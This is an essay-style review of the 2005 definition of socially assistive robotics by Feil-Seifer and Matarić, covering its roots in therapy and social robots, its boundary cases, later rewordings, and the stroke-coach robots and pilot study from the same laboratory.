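# The 2005 definition of socially assistive robotics by David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić

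## Assistive robots and social robots before 2005

Socially assistive robotics is the study and design of robots that help people through social interaction, such as talking, prompting or encouraging, without physical contact. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić of the Interaction Laboratory at the University of Southern California defined the field in the paper *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*. They presented it at the International Conference on Rehabilitation Robotics in Chicago, held from June 28 to July 1, 2005 (proceedings pp. 465–468). The paper describes socially assistive robotics as a distinct research area at the overlap of two existing fields, assistive robotics and socially interactive robotics.

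Socially assistive robots existed before the term was defined. At the conference where it presented the definition, the laboratory also reported on two such robots, one for stroke patients and one that took heart patients through breathing exercises after surgery. Most of the other examples in the paper came from other groups, some of whom considered themselves rehabilitation engineers and others builders of social robots.

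### Help by physical contact

Feil-Seifer and Matarić wanted the term "assistive robotics" to cover any robot that gives aid or support to a human user. They wrote that it had mostly meant robots that physically helped people with physical disabilities. They called this contact assistive robotics.

Therapy arms are the clearest example. A stroke often leaves a person with one weak arm, and practice helps restore its use. A therapy arm holds the patient's limb and either moves it through an exercise or helps the patient move it. Reinkensmeyer gives a first-hand history in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (2026). Neville Hogan started work on the first such device, MIT-MANUS, with a US National Science Foundation grant in 1989. Soon afterwards Reinkensmeyer, then a graduate student at Berkeley, and his lab mate Peter Lum built machines that trained both arms together. They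 had few ways to test the machines on patients, so they imitated a stroke by cutting off the blood flow in their own arms with a cuff. Reinkensmeyer's next device, the ARM Guide, helped patients reach towards targets around the body using a sliding rail on a swivel that locked in different directions.

Wheelchairs and other mobility aids made up another large part of the field. Feil-Seifer and Matarić cite a voice-controlled smart wheelchair from 1997, a robotic aid for blind people from 1999 and a motorised walker for older adults from 2003. They also cite manipulators, which are robot arms that handle objects for someone who cannot. Reinkensmeyer's first attempt at assistive robotics was a manipulator, an industrial robot he programmed to turn the pages of a book for a friend with cerebral palsy. It worked, but he calls it completely impractical because it cost $100,000 and took up a hundred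 square feet of floor.

Feil-Seifer and Matarić accepted this work but argued that the usual meaning of "assistive robotics" left out robots that keep convalescent patients company in hospital or talk to nursing home residents. Such robots already existed, and the paper's own list of assistive robots includes companion and educational robots alongside wheelchairs and arms. The claim about usage rests on their own reading of the literature because, as they pointed out, nobody had yet formally defined or surveyed assistive robotics. The claim seems right for stroke, at least. Two years later, *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* (Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues, 2007) still described the vast majority of rehabilitation robots as dependent on physical interaction.

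### Socially interactive robots

*A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots*, a 2002 technical report from Carnegie Mellon University by Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, reviewed robots "for which social interaction plays a key role" and gave no further definition. The three researchers added "interactive" because "social robot" already referred to robots that were social among themselves. Researchers had built such robots since the late 1940s, when Grey Walter's two robot tortoises steered towards each other's headlamps. Many were modelled on ants and worked in swarms where no individual mattered, whereas Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn were interested in robots that deal with people as individuals.

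They also wanted to set these robots apart from teleoperated ones. In teleoperation a person steers a machine from a distance, and whatever passes between the two is a matter of control. The survey concerns what its authors call peer-to-peer interaction, in which the robot takes the part of a partner or assistant. They listed the "human social" characteristics that such robots show:

- they express emotions, perceive them, or both;
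- they communicate in high-level dialogue;
- they learn or recognise models of other agents;
- they form social relationships and keep them up;
- they use natural cues such as gaze and gesture;
- they have a distinctive personality and character;
- they may learn or develop social skills.

Fong and colleagues did not say how many of these a robot must have. They listed the minimal criteria for a social robot as an open question, along with what separates a social robot from any robot that is well designed for human use. The class therefore has clear examples but no firm boundary. They placed Kismet, an expressive robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose only task was to engage people socially, at one end of the range, and robots that follow social norms in order to do another job at the other.

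Pearl was a mobile robot designed to give practical help in nursing homes. As a "cognitive orthotic", a support for memory and planning, it reminded residents to eat, use the bathroom or turn on a favourite television programme. As a guide, it could tell a resident about a physical therapy appointment and then lead the way to the exercise room, matching the resident's walking speed. When Pearl failed to understand someone, it could ask a clarifying question, and its developers showed that this adaptive dialogue lowered its error rate considerably. None of these tasks involved lifting or steadying anyone. Fong and colleagues classified Pearl as a service robot, in a group they called durative assistants, which help a person over a long period.

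Feil-Seifer and Matarić gave therapy its own section. The best-known robot in it is Paro, which Takanori Shibata's group in Japan modelled on a baby harp seal. The group built its robots for children and elderly people to handle, on the theory that touching something that responds can calm people, stimulate them or make them feel accompanied, as touching a pet does. A robot seal can also be used where animals aren't allowed, such as a ward where patients have allergies. Paro therefore helps people through a kind of relationship as well as through touch.

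The work on autism had a different purpose. In the Aurora project, Kerstin Dautenhahn (who co-wrote the survey) and her colleagues let one or two autistic children at a time play freely with mobile robots. The play gave the children chances to take turns and to communicate with any other child or adult in the room. These robots ran on their own, whereas an earlier trial had used a remote-controlled turtle with a single child. Dautenhahn's group also tried a humanoid doll, Robota, to encourage imitation. François Michaud's students in Canada built a range of robots for autistic children, from rolling balls to machines with arms and tails, on the view that different children would respond to different designs.

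The overlap between assistive and social robots that Feil-Seifer and Matarić named in 2005 was already visible in social robotics research in 2002. Fong and colleagues made a similar distinction when they wrote that robotic wheelchairs and robots for sensorimotor exercise are useful in the way a bicycle or a bus is, and are "clearly tools rather than interaction partners". They argued that interactivity makes a therapeutic robot social, and they expected it to have three benefits. A social robot can motivate patients and make a treatment easier to endure, it treats the patient as a social being, and in autism therapy the practice of social skills is itself the goal.

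They admitted that little experimental evidence supported the common belief that social abilities make a robot perform better, and they called for evaluation methods that could show an advantage over other means of therapy. They reported that Minerva, a museum guide robot with a moving face that looked angrier the longer visitors blocked its path, finished its tours faster than an earlier robot without such a face, whose average speed was about 20% lower. The two robots worked in different museums in different countries, so the face may not explain the difference. Jennifer Goetz and Sara Kiesler studied a task closer to assistance. They gave a robot two different personalities, measured how well people complied with an exercise routine, and found some evidence that people do not necessarily cooperate best with a charming robot. If that holds for patients, making a robot likeable and making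 it effective may require different designs.

*A survey of socially interactive robots*, the journal article that Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn published in 2003, is the better-known version of their survey. It omits the review of applications, so its readers would have missed most of these cases. Feil-Seifer and Matarić cite this version and gathered their own examples, including Pearl, Shibata's companion robots and the autism work.

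### A therapy that works by coaching

The 2005 paper is mainly motivated by constraint-induced therapy, a stroke treatment in which a therapist spends hours with a patient without moving the patient's arm. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* (Taub, Mark and Uswatte, 2014) traces the method to experiments with monkeys. A monkey that loses all feeling in one forelimb through surgery stops using the limb. Edward Taub concluded that the animal learns this habit soon after the operation and never unlearns it. Two things brought the limb back into use, sometimes after years: training in small steps, and restraint of the good limb, which left the animal nearly helpless unless it used the other. Taub supposed that people with a weak arm after a stroke develop the same "learned nonuse".

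For a patient the treatment takes two or three weeks. Morris, Taub and Mark (2006), in *Constraint-induced movement therapy*, set out the protocol of the laboratory that invented it:

1. The patient wears a padded mitt on the good hand, with a target of 90% of waking hours. Matarić and colleagues put it at the fourteen waking hours of the day. The mitt stops the fingers from doing anything useful but leaves the arm free to break a fall.
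2. On 10 or 15 consecutive weekdays the patient practises with the weak arm for up to six hours. The tasks are ordinary ones, such as moving pencils between bins, turning the pages of a newspaper or putting magazines on a shelf.
3. Much of the practice takes the form of "shaping". The patient repeats a small task in ten trials of 30 seconds, hears the result after each trial, and moves on to a slightly harder version as performance improves.
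4. The therapist gives feedback, suggests better movements, demonstrates tasks and encourages. Matarić and colleagues state that the therapist gives no physical assistance.
5. Outside the sessions a "transfer package" carries the practice into daily life. The patient signs a contract about which activities to do with the weak arm, keeps a diary, and goes over each day's difficulties with the therapist. To someone who could not pick up a sandwich one-handed, the therapist might suggest cutting it into quarters.

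The therapy is best known to the public for the mitt, but according to Morris and colleagues the mitt contributes relatively little to the outcome. Taub and colleagues describe an experiment in which four groups wore the mitt in the laboratory and trained for the same amount of time, but differed in whether they received shaping and whether they received the transfer package. Patients who had the transfer package improved 2.4 times as much in their everyday use of the arm as those who did not. This supports the case for a robot coach, since most of what seems to matter in the treatment is talk, record-keeping and persistence. Demonstration is the only one of the therapist's four activities in the sessions that requires a body.

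Constraint-induced therapy had also produced good results. In one controlled trial, patients with long-standing strokes initially used the weak arm 14% as much as before the stroke. After two weeks this rose to 52%, while a placebo group hardly changed. The figures come from a structured interview about 30 daily activities, so they measure what patients report doing at home. Feil-Seifer and Matarić called the therapy one of the most effective methods of rehabilitation before the results of the large multi-site trial were out, citing a description of that trial's methods. Wolf, Winstein and colleagues published the results in 2006 in *Effect of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy on Upper Extremity Function*. Reinkensmeyer regards their trial as the first rigorous, large-scale demonstration that movement training substantially improves recovery of the hand. Carolee Winstein, the paper's second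 author, also worked on the stroke robot in Southern California.

Constraint-induced movement therapy requires six hours a day of one-to-one attention, more than most health systems have the therapists to supply. Feil-Seifer and Matarić multiplied 730,000 strokes a year in the United States by a six-week recovery period and arrived at more than thirty million patient days. This overestimates demand, because the published protocol runs for only 10 or 15 weekdays. Even if every patient took part, the total would be between 7 and 11 million, and many patients cannot take part. The therapy requires some remaining movement in the hand, and Taub and colleagues estimate that the mild to moderate group they have mainly treated makes up about a quarter of people with chronic stroke. Coaching cannot help someone who cannot move the arm at all, and the only kind of machine that helps them may be one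 that moves the limb. Even a quarter of the demand would leave a shortage of therapists, but their time is not the only obstacle. *Timing and Dose of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy after Stroke*, a 2023 meta-regression, attributes the therapy's rare use partly to the long hours of constraint, which a robot would not shorten.

Feil-Seifer and Matarić had two further reasons to prefer a robot that does not touch the patient. The first is safety, because a motor strong enough to move a person's arm can also injure it, and a robot that only talks is easier to test and put into use. The second is that patients who move their own limbs learn skills that carry over better to other tasks. Reinkensmeyer's research lends this some support. His laboratory found that when a robot guides the arm too firmly, patients "slack", meaning that their own effort drops slowly and automatically. He still sees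 value in physical help that adjusts to the patient, because it lets a weak arm succeed, and he considers that success motivating in itself.

It is less clear that the coach had to be a robot. By 2004 Taub, Lum and others had built AutoCITE, a cabinet with eight task stations, sensors and a chair. A computer monitor gave the patient one instruction at a time, counted successful repetitions, and displayed the kind of encouragement a therapist would speak. Morris and colleagues report gains comparable to those of the therapy without automation. But AutoCITE could not follow a patient around the house. Morris and colleagues also credit the rapport between patient and therapist with getting people to take the mitt and the home practice seriously, and messages on a screen may not reproduce that rapport. In 2005 it was not known whether a robot would do better.

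## What the definition says and where its boundaries fall

Feil-Seifer and Matarić define socially assistive robotics (SAR) in two consecutive sentences. They first call it the intersection of assistive robotics and socially interactive robotics, so a robot belongs to SAR if it belongs to both of the older fields. They then add that SAR shares the goal of assistive robotics, which is to help people, but provides that help "through social interaction". These two versions are not quite equivalent, and whether some awkward cases count as SAR depends on which one is used. Later papers usually quote one or the other, and some quote both as if they meant the same thing.

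### Means and purpose

The definition implies two tests, one of how the robot helps and one of its purpose. The first separates SAR from contact assistive robotics. A therapy arm moves a patient's hand towards a shelf, while a robot coach talks the patient into reaching for the shelf unaided. Both exercises are physical and may have the same goal, so the test concerns only what the robot contributes. The paper's introduction has a stricter version, in which the robots help "through interaction and without physical contact". A robot that people stroke could meet the definition but not this stricter version.

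SAR differs from socially interactive robotics in its purpose. According to Feil-Seifer and Matarić, the goal of a socially interactive robot is close and effective interaction "for the sake of interaction itself", while the goal of a socially assistive robot is to create the same closeness in order to give assistance and achieve measurable progress in convalescence, rehabilitation, learning and the like. When discussing evaluation, they warn that a robot may appeal to its user and have no measurable effect on rehabilitation, or the reverse. A robot whose company patients enjoy but that doesn't speed their recovery therefore succeeds only as a social robot.

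A robot's purpose depends on how people use it, so the same machine can fall inside or outside the definition. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) give two examples in *On Healthcare Robots*, a report on regulation: AIBO, a toy robot that researchers have used in studies of dementia and loneliness, and NAO, a social robot for which healthcare is only one of many applications. AIBO is therefore socially interactive in a playroom and arguably socially assistive in a dementia study. Because toys and medical devices have to meet different safety rules, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch want manufacturers to state each robot's intended use.

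### A robot that lifts and talks

The two forms of the definition can give different results when a robot does two jobs. RIBA is a robot with human-like arms that can move a patient between a bed and a wheelchair, as Gul, Turner and Fuentes describe in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (2025). Suppose a similar robot also chatted with patients, and nervous patients would refuse to be lifted without the chat. This robot is assistive because it lifts people, and it is socially interactive as Fong and colleagues use the term because social interaction plays a key role in what it does. It therefore falls in the intersection, even though its arms, not its conversation, get the patient into the wheelchair.

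Calming a nervous patient can also count as help, but then the robot gives two kinds of assistance, and only the calming comes through social interaction. The second form of the definition is narrower because any robot that helps through social interaction belongs to both older fields, but a robot can belong to both without helping in that way.

The difference also affects robots that never touch anyone. *Towards Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children With Autism* quotes only the intersection form, and its example is MERA, an eldercare prototype that IBM built in 2016 on the humanoid robot Pepper. MERA helps through social interaction when it answers basic health questions. It also calculates heart and breathing rates from video of a person's face and detects falls. These functions help people without physical contact or social interaction.

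Some robots help people through neither contact nor social interaction. The 2005 paper has no name for this kind of help, though its examples include some. Feil-Seifer and Matarić list people with physical impairments among those whom socially assistive robots can serve, and in that entry they cite CERO, a robot that fetches and carries, and mention wheelchairs and manipulators. A robot can fetch a cup without touching or encouraging the person who wants it. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) puts robots that deliver medicines or disinfect rooms in a separate class of service robots. Its scheme has five classes, including one for sensors that monitor people in the background, and the paper notes that the classes often overlap in practice.

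### What socially interactive robotics already included

The test of purpose depends on a narrower description of socially interactive robotics than the original. Feil-Seifer and Matarić credit Fong with a term for robots "whose main task was some form of interaction", and their abstract describes these as robots that entertain. Fong and colleagues had required only that social interaction play a key role, and they listed therapeutic aids and educational tools among the uses of such robots, along with toys and research platforms. They wrote that a robot might need social skills either because its task requires them or because socialising is its primary function. They also discussed the "robot as persuasive machine", which changes how people behave or feel, with autism therapy as their example. A robot that persuades stroke patients to exercise would fit that description well.

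The narrower description would also exclude the stroke coach, the paper's leading example, from the field. If socially interactive robots pursue interaction only for its own sake, a robot that pursues rehabilitation is not one of them and cannot be in the intersection. The robots most likely to remain are companions for lonely people, since the interaction itself is the help. "Measurable progress" is also hardest to define for these robots.

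A more charitable reading is that the phrase about interaction for its own sake describes only the rest of socially interactive robotics (SIR), once SAR has its own name. The paper's scheme for describing a socially assistive robot gives this reading some support, because it keeps all eight of Fong's properties and adds four, as one would for a subclass. Feil-Seifer and Matarić also anticipated the complaint. They wrote that they did not mean "to create a schism within SIR" but to expand assistive robotics to include robots that work through social interaction. The word "within" suggests that they still saw SAR as part of the older field. Read this way, the definition is consistent, though the sentence that contrasts the two fields is badly worded.

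Feil-Seifer and Matarić wanted to widen the meaning of "assistive robotics", and have had mixed success. In 2021, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch adopted the wider sense, defining assistive robots as service robots that assist a user "through physical or social interaction". But they noted that the term still typically referred to physical support for people with physical disabilities. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* reserves "assistive robots" for machines such as robotic arms, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons, and lists socially assistive robots as a separate category, which is close to the usage Feil-Seifer and Matarić had hoped to change.

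### Five robots

The table applies both tests to robots from the literature that the 2005 paper drew on.

| Robot | Means: how it helps | Purpose: what the interaction is for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy arm | Moves the patient's limb, or helps the patient move it | Recovery of movement, which a therapist can measure | Contact assistive robotics |
| Kismet | Offers no help beyond its company | The interaction itself | Socially interactive robotics, not SAR |
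| Pearl | Speaks reminders and leads residents to appointments | Keeping to a daily routine | SAR, if keeping to a routine counts as progress |
| Paro | Responds to stroking and holding | Calm, stimulation and company | SAR if touch can be social; not SAR if the robot must avoid contact |
| Stroke coach | Tracks the weak arm, then reminds and praises | More practice with the weak arm | SAR |

The therapy arm, Kismet and the stroke coach are easy to classify, although even the coach had a task that was not social. Matarić and colleagues describe how it logged the patient's movements and reported them to the therapist. Its data came from a sensor strapped to the patient's arm, but the robot itself did not touch anyone.

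Pearl passes the test of means because it reminds and guides residents. It less clearly passes the test of purpose, which requires "measurable progress". A resident who needs a reminder to eat today will probably need one next month, so Pearl succeeds if nothing gets worse. Feil-Seifer and Matarić still cite Pearl as an example of help with daily life, and they suggest combining such help with tools that monitor compliance and performance. They probably meant "measurable progress" to cover any result that someone could check, such as the number of meals a resident misses. Fong and colleagues instead called Pearl a service robot, and Gul and colleagues called it a companion robot that uses motion sensors to detect falls.

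Paro is hard to classify under the definition because touch is central to how it works. Feil-Seifer and Matarić do not name it, but among their examples of robots for elderly people they cite a study by Wada, Shibata and colleagues of a companion robot meant to reproduce the effect of pets on stress and depression. That purpose fits the definition, because stress and depression are measurable. But if a robot has to help "without physical contact", the definition excludes one of the paper's own examples. If it only has to help through social interaction, Paro qualifies, since people stroke animals and hold hands for social reasons.

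The second reading fits the paper's reasoning better. Feil-Seifer and Matarić avoid contact partly for safety, but the danger comes from motors that push on a patient, whereas with Paro the person strokes the robot. A boundary between robots that exert force to do a physical job and robots that do not would keep Paro in the field and the therapy arm out. Feil-Seifer and Matarić do not use this boundary in the 2005 paper, because they treat "physical" and "social" as opposites.

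AutoCITE, the automated workstation for constraint-induced therapy, arguably passes both tests. Only the word "robot" keeps it out of SAR, and Feil-Seifer and Matarić do not define that word. They ask whether a computer or a handheld device would suffice, but treat this as a question for research. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch explicitly exclude chatbots and "virtual robots" because, in their view, a socially assistive robot uses its body to give assistance.

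### How later authors changed the wording

The first restatement, in a 2007 paper on stroke by Matarić and colleagues at the same laboratory, made the definition stricter. It kept the intersection form but, again for safety, required the help to come through "non-physical social interaction". The word "non-physical" implies that social interaction can also be physical, and it excludes that kind. Under this wording Paro is no longer a socially assistive robot, although the paper still lists companion robots as part of assistive robotics. The 2007 version also replaced "measurable progress" with specific goals in convalescence, rehabilitation, training or education. This allowed more kinds of result, but companion robots still don't clearly fit any of those goals.

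In *Socially Assistive Robots*, the abstract of a 2017 conference talk, Matarić still described machines that assist people "through social rather than physical interaction". *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) uses almost the same phrase, then gives the intersection form of the definition as if it merely explained that phrase.

Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, gave the clearest account of how the fields relate. They defined socially interactive robots as those that mainly use their social capabilities to do their job, which may be entertainment, information, assistance or a combination. Socially assistive robotics (SAR) typically covers assistance. This makes SAR part of socially interactive robotics and removes the suggestion that the field's other robots interact only for the sake of interaction. A museum guide robot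 falls under information, though the broad 2005 sense of "assistive robot" could have included it.

Deng and colleagues also wrote that these robots can achieve their primary functions without "functional physical work". Whether a robot does such work is a better test of how it helps than whether it makes physical contact. Paro passes because it doesn't lift or move anything. A robot that lifts patients into wheelchairs fails even if it also talks to them, so there is no need to decide whether its conversation plays a key role.

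*An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) loosens the boundary by describing SAR as giving assistance "primarily" through social interaction, and *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* uses the same word. Under this wording, a robot coach can hand over a towel and still count as socially assistive, but someone has to judge whether a robot's help is mainly social.

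Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch complained that a terminological "free for all" in social robotics had made it difficult to find robots that matched their definition. They kept the division between socially and physically assistive robots but described a gradient of physical interaction within each. Socially assistive robots range from NAO, which helps through social cues at a distance, to Paro, which encourages touch. Physically assistive robots range from machines in constant contact with the user to machines that do a task for the user with little or no contact. A physically assistive robot may therefore touch its user less than a socially assistive one does, so contact alone cannot distinguish the two.

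Their scheme also relaxes the requirement about purpose. They divide socially assistive robots into therapy robots, which serve a specific treatment under monitoring, and care robots, which provide social interaction and support in any setting. Keeping an elderly person company at home counts as care, with no need to measure progress. This fits companion robots much better than the 2005 wording does, but it barely distinguishes a care robot from any other social robot that a person likes having around.

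Some engineers want socially assistive robotics (SAR) to include physical contact. *Teaching a Robot Bimanual Hand-Clapping Games via Wrist-Worn IMUs* treats SAR as a branch of social robotics, a field that usually avoids contact, and notes that only a handful of studies of physical interaction with robots consider its social side. Fitter, Mohan and colleagues (2020), in *Exercising with Baxter*, also observed that almost no socially assistive robots touch people. They programmed Baxter, a human-sized, two-armed robot, to play eight exercise games, six of which involved contact, and fitted its arms with boxing pads for people to hit. About forty younger and older adults tried all eight games. Only games that were both social and physical reached the highest ratings for pleasantness, enjoyment and engagement.

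Touch may not explain the ratings, because the games also differed in music, pace and difficulty. None of the players had impaired arms. Still, if contact makes a coach more engaging, a definition that excludes contact leaves out a promising design. Fitter and colleagues placed their games at a "new intersection" of SAR and physical human-robot interaction, which suggests they understood SAR as a field without contact. Contact also makes safety a concern again. They chose Baxter partly for its flexible joints and impact-absorbing shell, and one participant broke a part of the robot.

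Most of this debate is about the word "physical". In *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the literature has not properly defined what makes these robots social. In their reading, the 2005 paper reduces this to producing speech and gestures and receiving direct input from a user. They say this leaves out sociocultural norms, awareness of the social environment and social intelligence.

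Feil-Seifer and Matarić list speech, gestures and direct input, such as a touchscreen menu, as the most common modes of interaction at the time. The objection is right that a list of channels cannot settle whether an exchange is social, since a ticket machine also has a touchscreen. But the list was not meant to define "social", and the paper also adopts Fong's properties, which include emotion, personality and a model of the user. Requiring social intelligence would not help either, because it would exclude a simple robot coach that gets patients to exercise. *Socially assistive robots' deployment in healthcare settings* (2021) argues instead that superficial social competence may be enough for some goals. Norms and social awareness seem more useful as standards for a good socially assistive robot than as conditions for being one.

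Olatunji and colleagues also loosen the definition themselves. They describe SARs as robots that "incorporate social interactions in the assistance they provide", and give the example of a friend who drops off a prescription and stays to talk about television or family news. The friend helps by delivering the prescription, and the conversation accompanies that help. A robot that did the same would fit the intersection form of the definition, even though it would not deliver the prescription through social interaction.

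The short form of the definition is still in use. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), which tests a robot that guides people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, describes socially assistive robots as guiding and supporting users through social interaction. Elsewhere the term has come closer to meaning any robot that helps people. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* lists physical care among these robots' typical functions. Demand may be part of the reason, since *Socially assistive robots' deployment in healthcare settings* cites a review that found older adults were particularly interested in physical help from these robots.

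Gul and colleagues broaden the term furthest. They begin with the usual definition, assistance through social interaction, but then divide SARs into "contact assistive robots" and "social interactive robots". Feil-Seifer and Matarić had used the first of these terms for robots that are not SARs. Gul and colleagues give RIBA, a robot that lifts patients, as an example of the physical kind. Their review is about trust, and they separate trust in a robot's reliability and competence from acceptance of the robot as a social partner. A patient being lifted depends almost entirely on the robot's competence, while someone who talks to a companion robot may care more about what kind of partner it is. A single measure of trust in "socially assistive robots" would therefore mix the two.

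## The scheme for describing a robot, applied to a stroke coach

The definition only sorts robots into those that are socially assistive and those that are not. To describe a robot in more detail, Feil-Seifer and Matarić used a taxonomy of twelve properties. They took eight of them from Fong and colleagues:

- embodiment, the ways in which the robot and its surroundings can affect each other;
- emotion, including its expression through voice, face and body;
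- dialogue, with or without words;
- personality, the qualities that make the robot distinctive;
- human-oriented perception, such as tracking people and recognising speech and gestures;
- user modelling, the information about a person that the robot uses to adapt to them;
- socially situated learning, often by imitating people;
- intentionality, behaviour that leads people to see the robot as having goals.

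All eight describe the robot. For assistive robots, Feil-Seifer and Matarić added the user population, the task, the sophistication of the interaction and the robot's role. User population and task describe who needs help and with what.

### Users and tasks

The paper lists five user populations: elderly people, people with physical impairments, people in convalescent care, people with cognitive disorders, and students. These populations overlap, so a seventy-year-old in hospital with a weak arm after a stroke belongs to the first three.

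The example tasks are tutoring, physical therapy, help with daily life and emotional expression. A tutoring robot could run spelling and maths drills while the teacher works with individual pupils. Physical therapy includes exercise for children with cerebral palsy, who need a lot of repetition and often resist it. A storytelling robot from 2000 built the exercises into a dance that went with the story. For emotional expression, other researchers had children with autism or heart disease make up stories and act them out with a robot, which gave the children a way to express worries about the future. Because the taxonomy lists task and population separately, someone designing a stroke coach can find the cerebral palsy robot under physical therapy, even though it serves different patients.

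The estimate of more than thirty million patient days a year comes from the entry on convalescent care and, even apart from the length of the therapy, is too high because it counts every stroke. In their report on the trial of constraint-induced therapy, Wolf and colleagues put the number of survivors at about 566,000, of whom 55% to 75% still have limited use of an arm three to six months later. At ten training days each, these patients would need about 3.1 to 4.2 million days a year, or as much as 19 to 25 million hours of one-to-one attention.

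Even that is probably too high. Wolf and colleagues enrolled 222 of the 3,626 people they screened, although some of their reasons for excluding people, such as an earlier stroke, might matter less in ordinary care. Feil-Seifer and Matarić also wrote of patient days "in a hospital", whereas patients in the trial went home between sessions.

### Both sides of the exchange

"Sophistication of interaction" covers how the robot communicates with the user and how the user responds. According to Feil-Seifer and Matarić, the earlier survey treated this under "emotion", which describes only the robot's side. In their section on emotion, Fong and colleagues discuss speech, facial expression and body language as ways for a robot to show feelings. For a coach, the patient's side matters at least as much. For example, a patient whose stroke has affected their speech may be unable to answer aloud when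 the robot praises them in a warm voice.

The paper lists the three most common means of interaction:

- Speech is the most natural, but recognising it in noisy places was still an open problem in 2005. The robot's own speech could be synthesised or recorded, depending on how much of the conversation its designers could script in advance.
- Gestures such as pointing direct attention to an object. In physical therapy, a robot also needs to recognise the position of the patient's body.
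- Direct input, through a touchscreen or a mouse, is quicker for choosing a place on a map or searching a schedule. For some users it may be the only option.

The criticism of the survey is only partly fair. Fong and colleagues cover the recognition of speech, gestures and faces under human-oriented perception, and they define dialogue as a joint process. The new property mainly puts both directions of the exchange in one entry. It also covers the touchscreen, which fits poorly among properties modelled on how people communicate with each other. But the name "sophistication" is misleading, because the paper gives no scale for ranking interactions.

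The last property, role, is the part the robot plays among the people around it. Robots had worked as companions in nursing homes, as therapy aids for grieving children and as social mediators for children with autism. A hospital robot may act like a nurse or like a medical instrument, and Feil-Seifer and Matarić argue that its designers need to identify the right role to choose its appearance and manner. The role depends on the task and the users, but also on the impression the robot makes, so patients may give it a role its designers did not intend. Feil-Seifer and Matarić add that a robot with several purposes may still need more specialised behaviour because of how people bond with it.

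### From the arm sensor to the therapist's log

The stroke robot that Matarić and colleagues described in 2007 was a wheeled base with a speaker and a camera. It followed the patient around indoors, using a laser scanner to find the patient's legs and sonar to help it avoid obstacles. The camera could turn towards the patient, look away or shake like a head. The coaching itself worked in three steps:

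1. The patient wore a motion sensor on the weak arm, on a Velcro strap like a wristwatch. It sent its readings wirelessly to the robot, which used the angle between the arm and the vertical to detect reaching. For free movement, the robot used the average rate at which the angle changed.
2. If the arm had been inactive for some time, the robot gave a gentle reminder. If the arm had been active, the robot gave praise.
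3. The robot logged the movements and reported them to the therapist, who could use them to adjust the treatment.

*Socially Assistive Robotics for Guiding Motor Task Practice* (Wade, Parnandi and colleagues, 2011) describes a later stroke coach from the same laboratory. It used Bandit, a humanoid torso with arms, a moving mouth and moving eyebrows. The table lists the four added properties for both robots.

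| Property | Wheeled robot, 2007 | Bandit, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| User population | Middle-aged stroke survivors with enough movement for the tasks | Stroke survivors aged 41 to 73, three to ten years after the stroke, with mild to moderate impairment |
| Task | Shelving magazines, or any voluntary movement of the weak arm | Guiding a ring along a wire puzzle without touching the wire |
| Sophistication of interaction | Robot: sounds or speech, and camera movements. Patient: arm movements and walking | Robot: speech, gestures and nods. Patient: performance on the puzzle and, in some coaching styles, stated preferences |
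| Role | Therapist's aide that monitors and encourages | Coach that instructs, guides and motivates |

The two robots have similar users and roles, and both tasks are arm exercises, so the robots differ mainly in how they interact. Bandit, for example, nodded differently depending on how positive its words were. A researcher could reasonably compare the two as ways of coaching the same kind of patient. Fong and colleagues had warned that socially interactive robots are hard to compare outside their target environment and use. The most useful thing the four properties add is a description of that use, through population, task and role.

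The properties are harder to separate in practice. Feil-Seifer and Matarić wanted to treat interaction separately from personality. Two years later, Matarić and colleagues named five of the twelve properties as the focus of their stroke research, including personality but not sophistication of interaction. They then described the robot's voice as the most prominent feature of its personality. Wade and colleagues introduce the field mainly through the older properties, such as embodiment, emotion and user models, though their list of areas where such robots have shown promise includes most of the 2005 example tasks.

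### The pilot study

Matarić and colleagues expected a livelier and more persistent robot to win more approval and to make patients follow its instructions better. They compared three styles:

- beeps and pings in response to the patient's movements, with no speech;
- a synthesised voice that gave each prompt only once;
- a recorded human voice that repeated its prompts.

The robot used each style with both tasks. The researchers could make the shelving harder by using heavier magazines or a higher shelf. Each person took part for about an hour.

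Matarić and colleagues report six runs per session and 36 runs in all, but they describe only three sessions, which would make 18 runs. The total is right if each of the two people in a session did six runs, one for every combination of task and style. The number of patients is harder to work out. Matarić and colleagues write that they held the first session with "a non-patient user" and only the other two with stroke survivors. That leaves four patients, or five if the non-patient's partner had also had a stroke, but they go on to describe "six stroke patients", two of them women.

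All the participants preferred the recorded voice to the synthesised one. Feil-Seifer and Matarić had already mentioned this preference in 2005, citing a technical report from October 2004, so at least some of the testing probably came before the definition. The preference is a problem for designers because a robot with a recorded voice can say only what someone has recorded. But the participants may have been reacting to the synthesisers of the time. Fong and colleagues rated synthesised speech well below synthesised facial expressions and noted that many elderly people found it hard to understand.

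Men generally preferred female voices and women preferred male ones. An earlier study outside assistive settings had found that users consistently preferred a male voice, and Matarić and colleagues concluded from the contrast that assistance brings its own biases. If only two of the participants were women, the finding about women's preferences is based on just those two people.

The more enthusiastic styles also received higher approval scores. But the recorded voice was always the persistent one and the synthesised voice never was, so the effects of voice and repeated encouragement on the scores cannot be separated. Matarić and colleagues wrote that the questionnaires "conclusively showed" that patients and therapists received the robot well. That claim is too strong for a sample of six, but the responses are fair evidence that stroke survivors will tolerate such a robot for an hour.

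The claim about compliance is weaker. Matarić and colleagues report that patients followed the exercise routine much better with the robot than in a control condition with no robot and no prompting. They give no figures, and they state in the same section that they did not specifically analyze compliance or the details of the motion data. Two tasks, three styles and six people account for all 36 runs, so the control runs must have been additional, but they do not report how many there were. Even a properly measured difference would not show that the robot itself helped, because the control condition also removed the prompting, and reminders from a timer with a loudspeaker might have had the same effect.

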